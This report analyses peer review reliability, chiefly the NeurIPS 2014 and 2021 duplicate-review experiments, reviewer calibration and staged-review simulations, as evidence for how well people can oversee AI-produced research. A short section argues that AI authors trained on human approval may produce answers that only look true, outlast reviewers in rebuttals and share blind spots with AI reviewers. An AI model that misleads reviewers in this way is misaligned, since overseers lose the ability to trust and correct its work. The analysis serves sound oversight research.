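# What peer review reliability studies imply for human oversight of AI-produced research

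## How peer review works and why it bears on AI-produced research

In peer review, experts who took no part in the research read what its authors submit to a journal or conference and judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. These reviewers are usually unpaid.

People who use AI systems for research now face much the same task as peer reviewers. AI-produced research is research whose ideas, experiments or text come mainly from an AI system, and oversight here means the checking people do to decide whether to rely on it. Peer review is the best-measured example of experts judging technical work they did not do, and many of the measurements come from machine learning. The field's large conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), review thousands of papers on a fixed timetable,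 and NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its own review process.

### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS (2026) main track rules show the usual sequence of peer review. Authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, appendices for proofs and experimental details, and an optional file of code and data. They may use any tool to prepare the paper, but a language model cannot be an author, so a person answers for all of it. Organisers can reject a paper without review if it breaks the format or anonymity rules. The rest go to reviewers who have declared their conflicts of interest and bid for the papers they want to read. About three reviewers read each paper in full, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, a simulation study of conference reviewing (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026).

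Each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose 5 for confidence affirm that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and those who choose 3 ("fairly confident") state that they did not. Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material. A reviewer can therefore follow every rule and recommend acceptance without verifying a proof or running any code.

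The area chair is a senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2026 NeurIPS began asking area chairs to write a first assessment before the authors reply, so that authors know which objections could change the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) justified this and other changes to the role by saying that area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program".

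Authors then respond to the reviews in a written rebuttal, which at NeurIPS may run to 10,000 characters for each review. The rebuttal can include new results, but the authors cannot revise the paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. Reviewers and the area chair can then question the authors further before discussing the paper privately, and reviewers whose view has changed revise their reviews. The area chair writes a final assessment and goes through the decisions with a senior area chair, whose job includes keeping standards consistent across area chairs. Area chairs can overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, but only with a justification as thorough as a full review. In 2026, the process took about twenty weeks, from the full-paper deadline on May 6 to the notification of authors on September 24.

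ICLR works in much the same way. Its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four per reviewer (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the submissions.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how far independent judgments of the same work agree, and validity is how accurately a judgment describes the work. Reliability is much easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the truth about any paper. Duplicate review measures it by giving copies of the same paper to two committees that do not know of each other. Each committee consists of the reviewers and area chair who judge one copy. The results give a figure for arbitrariness, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject. NeurIPS has tried duplicate review twice, and arbitrariness was about 50% each time.

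High agreement between committees would not have shown that they were accepting sound papers, as an invented example illustrates. Two committees review the same ten papers, and each must accept five. Papers A to E are sound. Papers F to J each contain an error that invalidates the main claim, but F, G and H are very well written. The first committee accepts A, B, F, G and H, and the second accepts A, F, G, H and J. They share four of their five choices, so arbitrariness is 20%, compared with an average of 50% for committees that drew lots. Yet the first committee accepted three flawed papers and the second accepted four, whereas drawing lots would have let through an average of 2.5.

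The same case can illustrate the detection rate, which is the share of known errors that a reviewer or panel reports. If the first committee pointed out the errors in I and J and the second pointed out only the error in I, their detection rates would be 40% and 20%. Nobody has a complete list of a real paper's errors, so researchers plant known errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find. A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, the criticisms that the paper itself shows to be wrong, because a reviewer who objected to every line would catch every error.

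A taste that all reviewers share can make committees agree more while making their scores less accurate. Suppose a committee's score for a paper is q + b + e, where q is the paper's true merit, b is the effect of the shared taste (for fluent prose, say), and e is noise specific to that committee. If the three are independent, with variances Q, B and E, the correlation between two committees' scores is (Q + B)/(Q + B + E), and the correlation between one committee's score and true merit is the square root of Q/(Q + B + E). With Q and E both at 1 and no shared taste, the committees' scores correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.71 with true merit. If B is also 1, the correlation between committees rises to 0.67, but the correlation with true merit falls to 0.58.

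In this model, a committee's correlation with the truth can never exceed the square root of its correlation with another committee. Committees that barely agree therefore cannot be good judges, but close agreement does not guarantee good judgment.

Arbuzov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated conference. They gave each paper a presentation effect that was separate from its quality and had half the variance. The share of accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again rose from about 51% to 56%. But papers whose true quality ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% were accepted 66% of the time, down from 75%. Nobody has measured how much presentation sways reviewers, so the size of the effect is assumed and the simulation shows only the direction of these changes.

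Reviewers are well calibrated if the same score, or the same stated confidence, means the same thing from each of them and matches outcomes. Two reviewers might rank ten papers identically while one gives 4s and 5s and the other gives 2s and 3s, so a paper's average score would depend on which of them reviewed it. Confidence scores have the same problem. A reviewer who reports a confidence of 5 should be right more often than one who reports a 2, but NeurIPS advises its area chairs to rely on the quality of a review rather than its confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

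If experts who review human work disagree with one another, miss errors or give way when authors answer back, what can we rely on them to do when an AI system writes and defends the paper? The answer may well differ by task, which is why these distinctions matter. Reviewers who cannot agree on which papers a conference should accept might still be good at finding the flawed step in an argument, or the reverse.

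### Checking as the scarce resource

The question is more pressing because expert attention is scarce. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 2026 round took about 92,000 reviews and 184,000 hours of expert time, or 92 working years, most of it spent on papers that the conference then rejected. This assumes two hours per review, which is a guess at how long a proper review takes. At one hour per review, the total would still be 46 working years. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs another large conference, had nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before.

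Conferences can recruit more reviewers, but qualified ones are harder to find. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 members, a faster increase than in its submissions. ICLR asks each paper's authors to provide a reviewer with a suitable record from among themselves, but about a fifth of its 2026 submissions lacked one, according to ICLR's own count, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues. For 2027, ICLR caps submissions at 20 per author and restricts authors who have never published at a major venue.

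It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from AI systems, since a count of submissions does not show who or what wrote them. One clear sign of AI use is a citation to a publication that does not exist, which the chairs of ICLR found in many of the 2026 submissions. They used a program to compare references with bibliographic databases, but it wrongly flagged many, such as foreign titles that authors had translated into English. So at least three people looked at every flagged paper before the chairs rejected any, even though whether a cited paper exists is one of the easiest things to check in science.

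Scientists who use AI spend time checking its output well before they submit a paper. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told the journalist Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week. About 44% of the scientists also said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

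These are self-reports, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of usage logs from 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise something in its output. The logs don't capture checking done outside the chat, so the true share is probably higher.

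Some fields' results are harder to check than others, and mathematics is the easiest case. Codreanu pointed out to Hall that formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is right, whereas someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. When a computer program has verified every step of a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result matters. Most machine learning research has no comparable check. Its claims rest on experiments, which a reviewer with a few hours will seldom repeat.

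Submission counts also do not capture the loss of the author's own check, which has always come before peer review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that every publication system assumes this check, and that it disappears when one researcher's AI agents produce more than the researcher can read, as theirs did. They also argue that no amount of later review can replace it. They did not measure this, and a sufficiently thorough review might be enough, but the review form described above does not require one. The rule that a human author must answer for the paper assigns responsibility but does not give the author time to check the work.

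### What changes when the author is an AI system

Findings about human authors apply only partly to AI authors. A person writes a few papers a year, while an AI system can write another whenever someone pays for the computing, so a procedure that works for dozens of papers may fail for thousands. Developers also train language models partly on human approval. As Verma explains, annotators mark which of several answers they prefer, and training moves the model towards answers of that sort. Annotators like true answers, but they can also like answers that only look true, and a reviewer short of time can make the same mistake. In a rebuttal, an AI author can answer every objection in full, and keep doing so long after the reviewers have tired of the exchange. It may also make the same errors as an AI reviewer, a language model that reviews papers. AAAI has already attached one such review to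 each of 22,977 papers. If the writer and the reviewer derive from the same model, both may overlook the same fault, and they would then agree about the paper much as the two committees agreed about F, G and H.

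## The NeurIPS experiments that sent the same papers to two committees

NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are the only experiments that directly measure how a conference's decisions would change with different reviewers. Huang's study tries to estimate the same thing from public review scores. Such experiments are rare partly because they require extra reviewing. In 2021, the duplicates added about 10% to the workload of a programme committee of more than 9,000 volunteers.

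### How the chairs set up the experiments

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference (then abbreviated NIPS), picked 170 of its 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the programme committee in two for these papers (Lawrence, 2015, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*). They assigned reviewers to the halves at random, then made some choices by hand so that both had experts in every area. Four papers dropped out before a decision, leaving 166. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did, and Lawrence accepts that they may have favoured those papers slightly.

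*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment. The chairs picked 10% of papers at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split those people at random between two copies of the paper, so each paper had its own pair of committees. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, and anyone who later joined the review of one copy could not see the other. Nobody on the committees knew about the experiment, and the copies carried the numbers of withdrawn submissions so that reviewers could not identify them by number. When the first reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration.

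Authors found out the day before their reviews arrived. The chairs asked them to answer the two sets of reviews independently and to tell nobody.

In both years, each committee took its copy of a paper through first reviews, a rebuttal and a discussion to a recommendation, so the comparison covers the whole review process. Who saw which copy was largely random. Because both committees had the same paper, any difference between their recommendations came from the people involved or from something that happened during the review.

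### How often the committees disagreed

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021 without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 | 462 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
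| Arbitrariness | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Chance that the other committee accepts a rejected paper | 17.6% | 14.9% | 18.0% |

The 2014 counts come from Lawrence and the 2021 counts from Beygelzimer and colleagues. Authors withdrew 118 of the 2021 papers after seeing the reviews. The last column excludes them, as Huang recommends.

If each committee in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, the chance of the first accepting a paper and the second rejecting it would have been 0.227 × 0.773, or about 17.5%. The reverse would have been equally likely, so the two would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%, about a third less.

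Arbitrariness uses the same 203 papers with a different denominator. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases the other committee did not accept the paper, and 203/401 is 50.6%. If the committees had accepted papers at random, arbitrariness would have been 77.3%, so the real figure is again about a third lower. The two reductions match because arbitrariness is always d/(2a), where d is the rate of disagreement and a is the acceptance rate. Either figure can therefore be calculated from the other if the acceptance rate is known.

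Both numbers are correct, but each is misleading on its own. The 23% disagreement rate sounds reassuring because both committees rejected most of the submissions. Of the 679 papers on which they agreed, 580 were rejections, so the rate doesn't show how little they agreed about what to accept. The 50.6% of accepted papers that the other committee rejected sounds like a coin toss, but that figure leaves out all the agreement about rejections. It also doesn't show that both committees accepted 99 of the same papers, when drawing lots would have given them about 46. An author about to submit a paper might care most about the first number, but a reader wondering how much a paper's acceptance means needs the second.

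Early commentators gave higher estimates of the 2014 experiment's arbitrariness. *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014) put it at 57%. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers but didn't have the full table, so he assumed that each had accepted 37 or 38 papers, in line with the conference's target rate of 22.5%. They had actually accepted 43 and 44. John Langford, who named the arbitrariness measure in a 2015 article for Communications of the ACM, used a similar acceptance rate and estimated about 60%.

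Whether a rejected paper's chance of getting in on a second try fell between the experiments depends on how withdrawn papers are counted. It fell from 17.6% to 14.9% if they count as rejected by both committees, but rose to 18.0% if they are excluded. Excluding them also raises disagreement from 23.0% to 26.6%. Authors mostly withdraw papers after bad reviews, so both committees would probably have rejected many of the 118 withdrawn papers, and the true figures should lie between the two columns. Arbitrariness is the same either way, since neither committee accepted a withdrawn paper.

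Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could have missed a moderate change in either direction because the 2014 experiment covered only 166 papers. From that sample, Lawrence estimates that a rerun of the 2014 conference would have kept anywhere from 38% to 64% of its accepted papers.

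More recently, Huang fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public scores for 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. Huang also checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per committee, the model gave 21.9% disagreement, below the actual 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may also be somewhat low.

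### Agreement about the best papers

In the 2021 experiment, the two committees disagreed even about which papers were best. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a talk (an "oral") or a smaller distinction (a "spotlight"), and the rest are posters only. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for orals or spotlights, and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about 0.8 expected from random selection.

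The two committees disagreed on just 5.4% of papers, because neither chose the vast majority of them. Yet 48 of their 54 choices, or 89%, were not shared. Reporting only the 5.4% would suggest that committees are very good at agreeing on the best work.

In their first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that when one committee chose a paper as a spotlight, the other rejected it more than half the time. Their table shows that the other committee accepted, in some form, 22 of 48 spotlight choices (46%) and 170 of 347 poster choices (49%). Papers that one committee chose as spotlights were therefore no more likely to be accepted by the other than papers it chose as posters. The other committee accepted all six papers chosen as orals, though only as posters, and six papers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

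Part of the explanation may be that the people choosing orals and spotlights also consider how broad an audience a paper will interest, which is more a matter of taste than soundness is. Arbitrariness also depends on how selective a conference is. Area chairs had marked which of their recommendations could easily move up or down a level, and Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to simulate stricter and more lenient conferences.

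| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Arbitrariness | Improvement on random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 8% |
| Accepted papers, minus posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Accepted papers, plus rejections marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

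Raw arbitrariness would rise with selectivity even if reviewers judged every paper equally well. Lawrence (2024) explains in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that when a conference accepts few papers, it could wrongly accept many more than it could wrongly reject, and the cut-off often falls where many papers are of similar quality. The last column gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for the acceptance rate. The stricter conferences still do worse on that measure, while the more lenient one does no better than the real conference. If one panel picked the best handful of results from a large pool, another panel would probably pick a rather different handful.

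Price suggested a "messy middle" to explain such results, in which some papers are clear acceptances, some are clear rejections, and the rest are accepted or rejected at random. The simplest version has no clear acceptances, and it fits the 2021 totals closely. A conference that reliably rejected 54% of papers and accepted each of the others with a probability of 49% would accept 22.7% overall, and two such committees would disagree on 23.0%. Other mixtures fit too. For 2014, Price found that the totals were also compatible with 7% of papers as clear acceptances and random decisions on the other 93%. It is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of the randomness lies near the cut-off.

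### What the disagreements were about

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the reviews of the other copy wherever the committees had disagreed, and asked for their view of the disagreement. They responded for 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

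The gap between 45% and 7% is suspicious. If two committees reach opposite decisions and only one can be right, impartial judges with the same evidence should side with the other committee about half the time. Excluding those who called the paper borderline, these area chairs did so about one time in seven. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People find it hard to change their opinions, different papers appeal to different people, and the area chairs who answered may have been more diligent and made better decisions in the first place. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, especially as both committees answered for only 18 papers. Still, it gives little reason to expect an expert to abandon a verdict after reading a contrary review.

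The written comments described three kinds of case. In some, one committee had simply felt more generous or more excited about a borderline paper. In others, experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found an important problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

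Missed problems matter most for oversight, because someone who only wants to know whether a result is true can ignore differences in taste but not a missed error in a proof. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report how many disagreements came from missed problems. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later compared the two sets of reviews issue by issue and found that most criticisms from one committee did not appear in the other's reviews.

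Even when everyone on one committee agreed, the other committee could reach the opposite decision. On 24 papers, about one in eight of the disagreements, every member of one committee favoured acceptance and every member of the other favoured rejection. This figure alone is not enough to calculate the risk that a second committee will overturn a unanimous decision, because that also requires the total number of unanimous committees.

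Committees agreed even less about ethics. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and one committee flagged 23 papers while the other flagged 22. Only 3 papers got flags from both. No quota limited these flags, so competition for places cannot explain the disagreement. Reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag, and some may never have noticed the issue. Either way, the absence of ethical concerns from one committee was very little evidence that another committee would raise none.

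Some of the disagreement may be impossible to remove. In a separate survey of the 2021 authors, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer could. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in the 2014 scores to subjective opinion.

### The fatal-flaw rule

When only one committee wanted to accept a paper, the 2021 chairs accepted it unless the other committee had found a "fatal flaw". The example they gave authors was an error in a major result that could not easily be fixed. The chairs made the final decisions. Because of this rule, the conference accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected.

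The rule applied to six papers. The chairs rejected four of them for fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted each. A committee had chosen one of these four as a spotlight, marking it for special attention. The committees could not agree on whether the flaws in the other two papers were fatal. The chairs accepted both on conditions that the two committees wrote together, and both papers eventually appeared at the conference.

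Six cases out of 203 disagreements is only 3%, which suggests that most disagreements were about whether a paper was good enough, and few were about a fatal error. This doesn't show that fatal flaws are rare among accepted papers, because the rule could only catch a flaw that one of the committees had found. If both missed it, both might accept the paper, and it would count as one of the 99 successes.

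A rough calculation can illustrate how many fatally flawed papers got past both committees. Suppose that each committee would accept a flawed paper if it missed the flaw, and that each has the same probability p of finding it, independently of the other. Then for every paper where exactly one committee finds the flaw, there are on average (1 − p)/(2p) papers where neither does. The experiment found four papers where only one committee caught the flaw, so about two more got past both if committees find half of all fatal flaws, eight if they find a fifth, and eighteen if they find a tenth. These figures are only illustrations, since p is unknown and four papers is a very small sample. They are also probably too low for any given p, because a flaw that is hard for one committee to see is usually hard for the other as well.

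### Possible weaknesses in the 2021 result

The headline figure may exaggerate the disagreement because it includes borderline decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested this using the area chairs' marks. They stopped counting a pair of decisions as inconsistent if one area chair had rejected the paper and the other had accepted it but marked it as a possible rejection, or if one had accepted it as an ordinary poster and the other had rejected it but marked it as a possible acceptance. This lowered the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%.

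That reduction still leaves about 141 of the 203 disagreements, so area chairs had marked only around 30% of the disputed papers as close calls before they knew about the other committee. Once they knew, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. Hindsight may have made some firm decisions look close, although the two figures cover different sets of papers and some area chairs had forgotten to update their marks when a decision changed. The 16.0% disagreement rate is not comparable with the random baseline of 35.1%, because random decisions would also disagree less under the same allowance.

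A second worry is that authors did not defend both copies equally. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed rebuttal only for the copy with the higher scores. In 50 cases, authors commented on that copy and ignored the other. If rebuttals help, this would make the two decisions differ more often, and committees would look less consistent than they are. Uneven effort might also explain why committees recommended only 22.7% of the duplicated papers for acceptance, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment.

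Authors' uneven effort on the two copies probably did not cause much of the disagreement. Of the 50 papers whose authors ignored one copy, the conference accepted only two, so nearly all of them failed with both committees. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was also almost as weak before the rebuttals as after them. Milder differences in effort could have had some effect, but nobody measured them.

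A different weakness of the 2014 experiment was that the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates. The committees accepted a slightly larger share of these papers than of the rest, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The 2021 design removed this problem and the level of arbitrariness was nearly the same, so it is hard to attribute the finding to a quirk of either experiment.

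Both experiments measured competitive selection, in which a committee has to reject most submissions. Someone overseeing AI-produced research does not have to rank results and can accept every sound one or none. Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS was about whether a paper was good enough for a limited number of places. That disagreement may not apply to overseeing AI-produced research, but reviewers' failure to notice flaws in proofs and methods would.

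### Scores, citations and correctness

None of these figures shows which committee was right. Langford pointed out that a conference could eliminate arbitrariness without anyone reading the papers, by applying a fixed rule to a string of characters computed from each paper's file. Lawrence argues that a consistently wrong review system would be far worse than an inconsistently wrong one, because a good paper rejected by the inconsistent system could be accepted on resubmission. Experiments in *APRES* (2026), a paper on using AI to revise and evaluate papers, found that language models can agree with one another much more than the NeurIPS committees did, but this is evidence only that AI reviewers can be consistent, not that their judgments are right.

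Disagreement between committees limits how accurate their scores can be. The two committees' average final scores in 2021 correlated at 0.586, so under the simple model described earlier, a committee's scores could have correlated with true merit at no more than 0.77.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) used citations after seven years as an outside measure of the quality of the 2014 submissions. Across all papers, those with higher scores had more citations. But acceptance at NeurIPS brings a paper attention, which could explain this pattern without any foresight by the reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked at accepted and rejected papers separately. Scores and citations were essentially unrelated among accepted papers, with a correlation of about 0.05, compared with 0.22 among rejected papers. Lawrence repeated the analysis in 2024 with nearly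 ten years of citations and saw the same pattern.

Reviewers may be able to recognise weak papers but unable to tell good ones from great ones. However, some of the difference between the correlations for accepted and rejected papers is a statistical artefact. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) followed a normal distribution and had a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation would drop to about 0.15 among the top 23% by score and to about 0.23 among the rest. The actual correlation for rejected papers almost exactly matches this prediction, while the one for accepted papers is lower. Reviewers therefore do seem to have had little idea which accepted papers would matter, though the evidence for this is weaker than a correlation near zero suggests.

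Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. But neither later publication nor a citation count establishes that a paper is correct. Researchers cite papers because they are useful, well known or easy to build on, and sometimes to dispute them, so a paper with a flawed proof can receive more citations than a sound one.

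## Reviewer calibration and what more reviewers add

A NeurIPS committee usually has only three or four reviews of each paper, and each score depends on the reviewer as well as the paper. Some reviewers give low scores to everything, while others are fair overall but happen to dislike a particular paper. A conference can correct for habitual strictness by adjusting a reviewer's scores, but it can only reduce the effect of one reviewer's opinion of a particular paper by collecting more reviews.

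### Quality, strictness and opinion

Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for strictness, using a model they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. It treats the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as a sum:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here f is the paper's quality as all its reviewers see it, b is how strict or generous the reviewer usually is, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper.

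These can be separated because reviewers score some of the same papers. Suppose a reviewer scores four papers about a point lower than the papers' other reviewers do. They all read the same papers, so the papers' quality cannot explain the gap, and the reviewer is probably strict. If the reviewer is a point lower on only one of the four, the gap more likely reflects an opinion about that paper.

The 2014 conference had 1,678 papers, 1,474 reviewers and about 6,000 scores, so there were more unknown terms than scores. Cortes and Lawrence therefore assumed that quality, strictness and opinion each follow a normal distribution. The variances that best fitted the scores were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for strictness and 1.27 for opinion. Strictness accounts for only 9% of the total variance. With strictness removed, opinion makes up 1.27 of the remaining 2.55, which is why they call about half of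 the variation subjective.

Calling this half "subjective" is slightly misleading, because it includes everything in a score that the other reviewers do not share. If only one reviewer notices that a proof is wrong and gives the paper a low score for it, that difference also counts as subjective.

Correcting for strictness is fairer to authors who happen to get harsh reviewers, but the correction can only be partial. If a reviewer scored the four papers one point too low on average, the best estimate of their strictness would be 0.24/(0.24 + 1.27/4), or 0.43 points, even if the papers' true quality were known. The rest could reflect unfavourable opinions of those particular papers. The model also gives each reviewer a single offset, so it cannot correct for someone who is harsh only on theory papers.

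A perfect correction would not make committees much more consistent either. With these variances, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.72 before the correction and 0.75 after it. Adding a fourth reviewer to each group without the correction would raise the correlation to 0.77.

Real committees agreed much less than this. Cortes and Lawrence measured a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores and considered it consistent with the 0.50 from their model. But 0.50 is the model's correlation between two single reviews, and averages of three should correlate at 0.75. The measured correlation is about three standard errors below that (standard error 0.065). Reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with one another more than with the other committee's reviewers. They may have influenced each other, in which case the model's estimate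 of paper quality would include views they reached together.

### How many reviewers it takes

Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their model directly to the correlation of 0.55. They set the variance of quality to 1 and gave each review its own independent noise with variance v. Averaging k reviews divides the noise variance by k, so a panel's average score has a variance of 1 + v/k. Two panels share only the paper's quality, so their averages correlate at 1/(1 + v/k), or k/(k + v). With three reviews per panel, v must be 2.45 to give a correlation of 0.55.

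| Reviews per panel | Correlation between panels | Correlation with shared quality | Correlation between panels if some noise is common to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Going from three reviews to eight raises the correlation between panels by 0.22, and the next fourteen reviews add only 0.13. At two hours per review, a panel of 22 would take 44 hours per paper. The number 22 is uncertain. Reaching 0.90 would take about 17 reviews if the true correlation between three-review panels were one standard error above 0.55, and about 29 if it were one standard error below.

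The last column uses a less favourable version of the model, which Arbuzov and colleagues also tested. In it, each review has independent noise with a variance of 1, and everyone who reads the paper in the same round shares a further error with a variance of 0.485. Three reviews still give a correlation of 0.55, so the NeurIPS measurement cannot distinguish between the two versions. But in this version, no number of reviewers can raise the correlation above 1/1.485, or 0.67. If the shared error comes from reviewers influencing one another, they should record their judgments separately before they talk.

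Averaging scores can also hide an error that a reviewer has found. Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will find an error, but if seven reviewers give a paper 5 out of 6 and the eighth gives it 1 because the main theorem is false, the average is still 4.5.

### A simulated conference with staged review

Collecting more judgments through full reviews takes a lot of work, so Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a procedure that takes less. An AI reviewer first rejects a fifth of the submissions. For each remaining paper, an AI system drafts a short summary of the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and the paper's authors correct it. Twenty authors who submitted other papers each rank the summary against nine others. The best 30% of submissions get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts papers based on the combined ranking. No conference has tried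 the full procedure, so all the figures below are computed.

| | Three full reviews of every paper | Staged review | Staged review, rankings three times as noisy | Staged review, some noise common to all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per submission | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance of acceptance for a paper between the top 3% and top 10% | 74% | 95.5% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| Share of accepted papers that new readers would accept again | 50.5% | 72.6% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

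To accept papers in that tier as reliably with full reviews alone, a conference would need about fifteen per paper, or 30 hours.

The gain depends heavily on the main simulation's assumption that ranking a summary is as accurate as a full review. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Ranking a summary takes about six minutes, so twenty rankings take two hours, the same as one full review. The closest precedent comes from the ALMA observatory, where applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Their rankings varied about as much as panel reviewers' scores did before discussion, but they were reading short proposals, not summaries of longer papers. In the simulation, staged review falls to the level of today's system only when the authors who do the reading are about six times as noisy as current reviewers.

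"Quality" in this model includes any taste that all readers share. A summary also states a paper's claims, and a false claim can sound as impressive as a true one. Arbuzov and colleagues leave checking the claims to the full reviews but do not simulate that check. Their results therefore concern ranking papers and provide no evidence about finding errors.

### Agreement in journals and grant panels

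Reviewer agreement is also low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average was 0.34 for intraclass correlations and similar coefficients. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the manuscripts. The average for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on decisions, was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 35% improvement on random decisions at NeurIPS in 2021 is a kappa of 0.35, but it compares whole committees, which should agree more than single reviewers.

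Grant reviewers are no more reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the highest value matches the single-review figure in the table above. The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability, but they used three to five. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports a coefficient of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, based on 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals.

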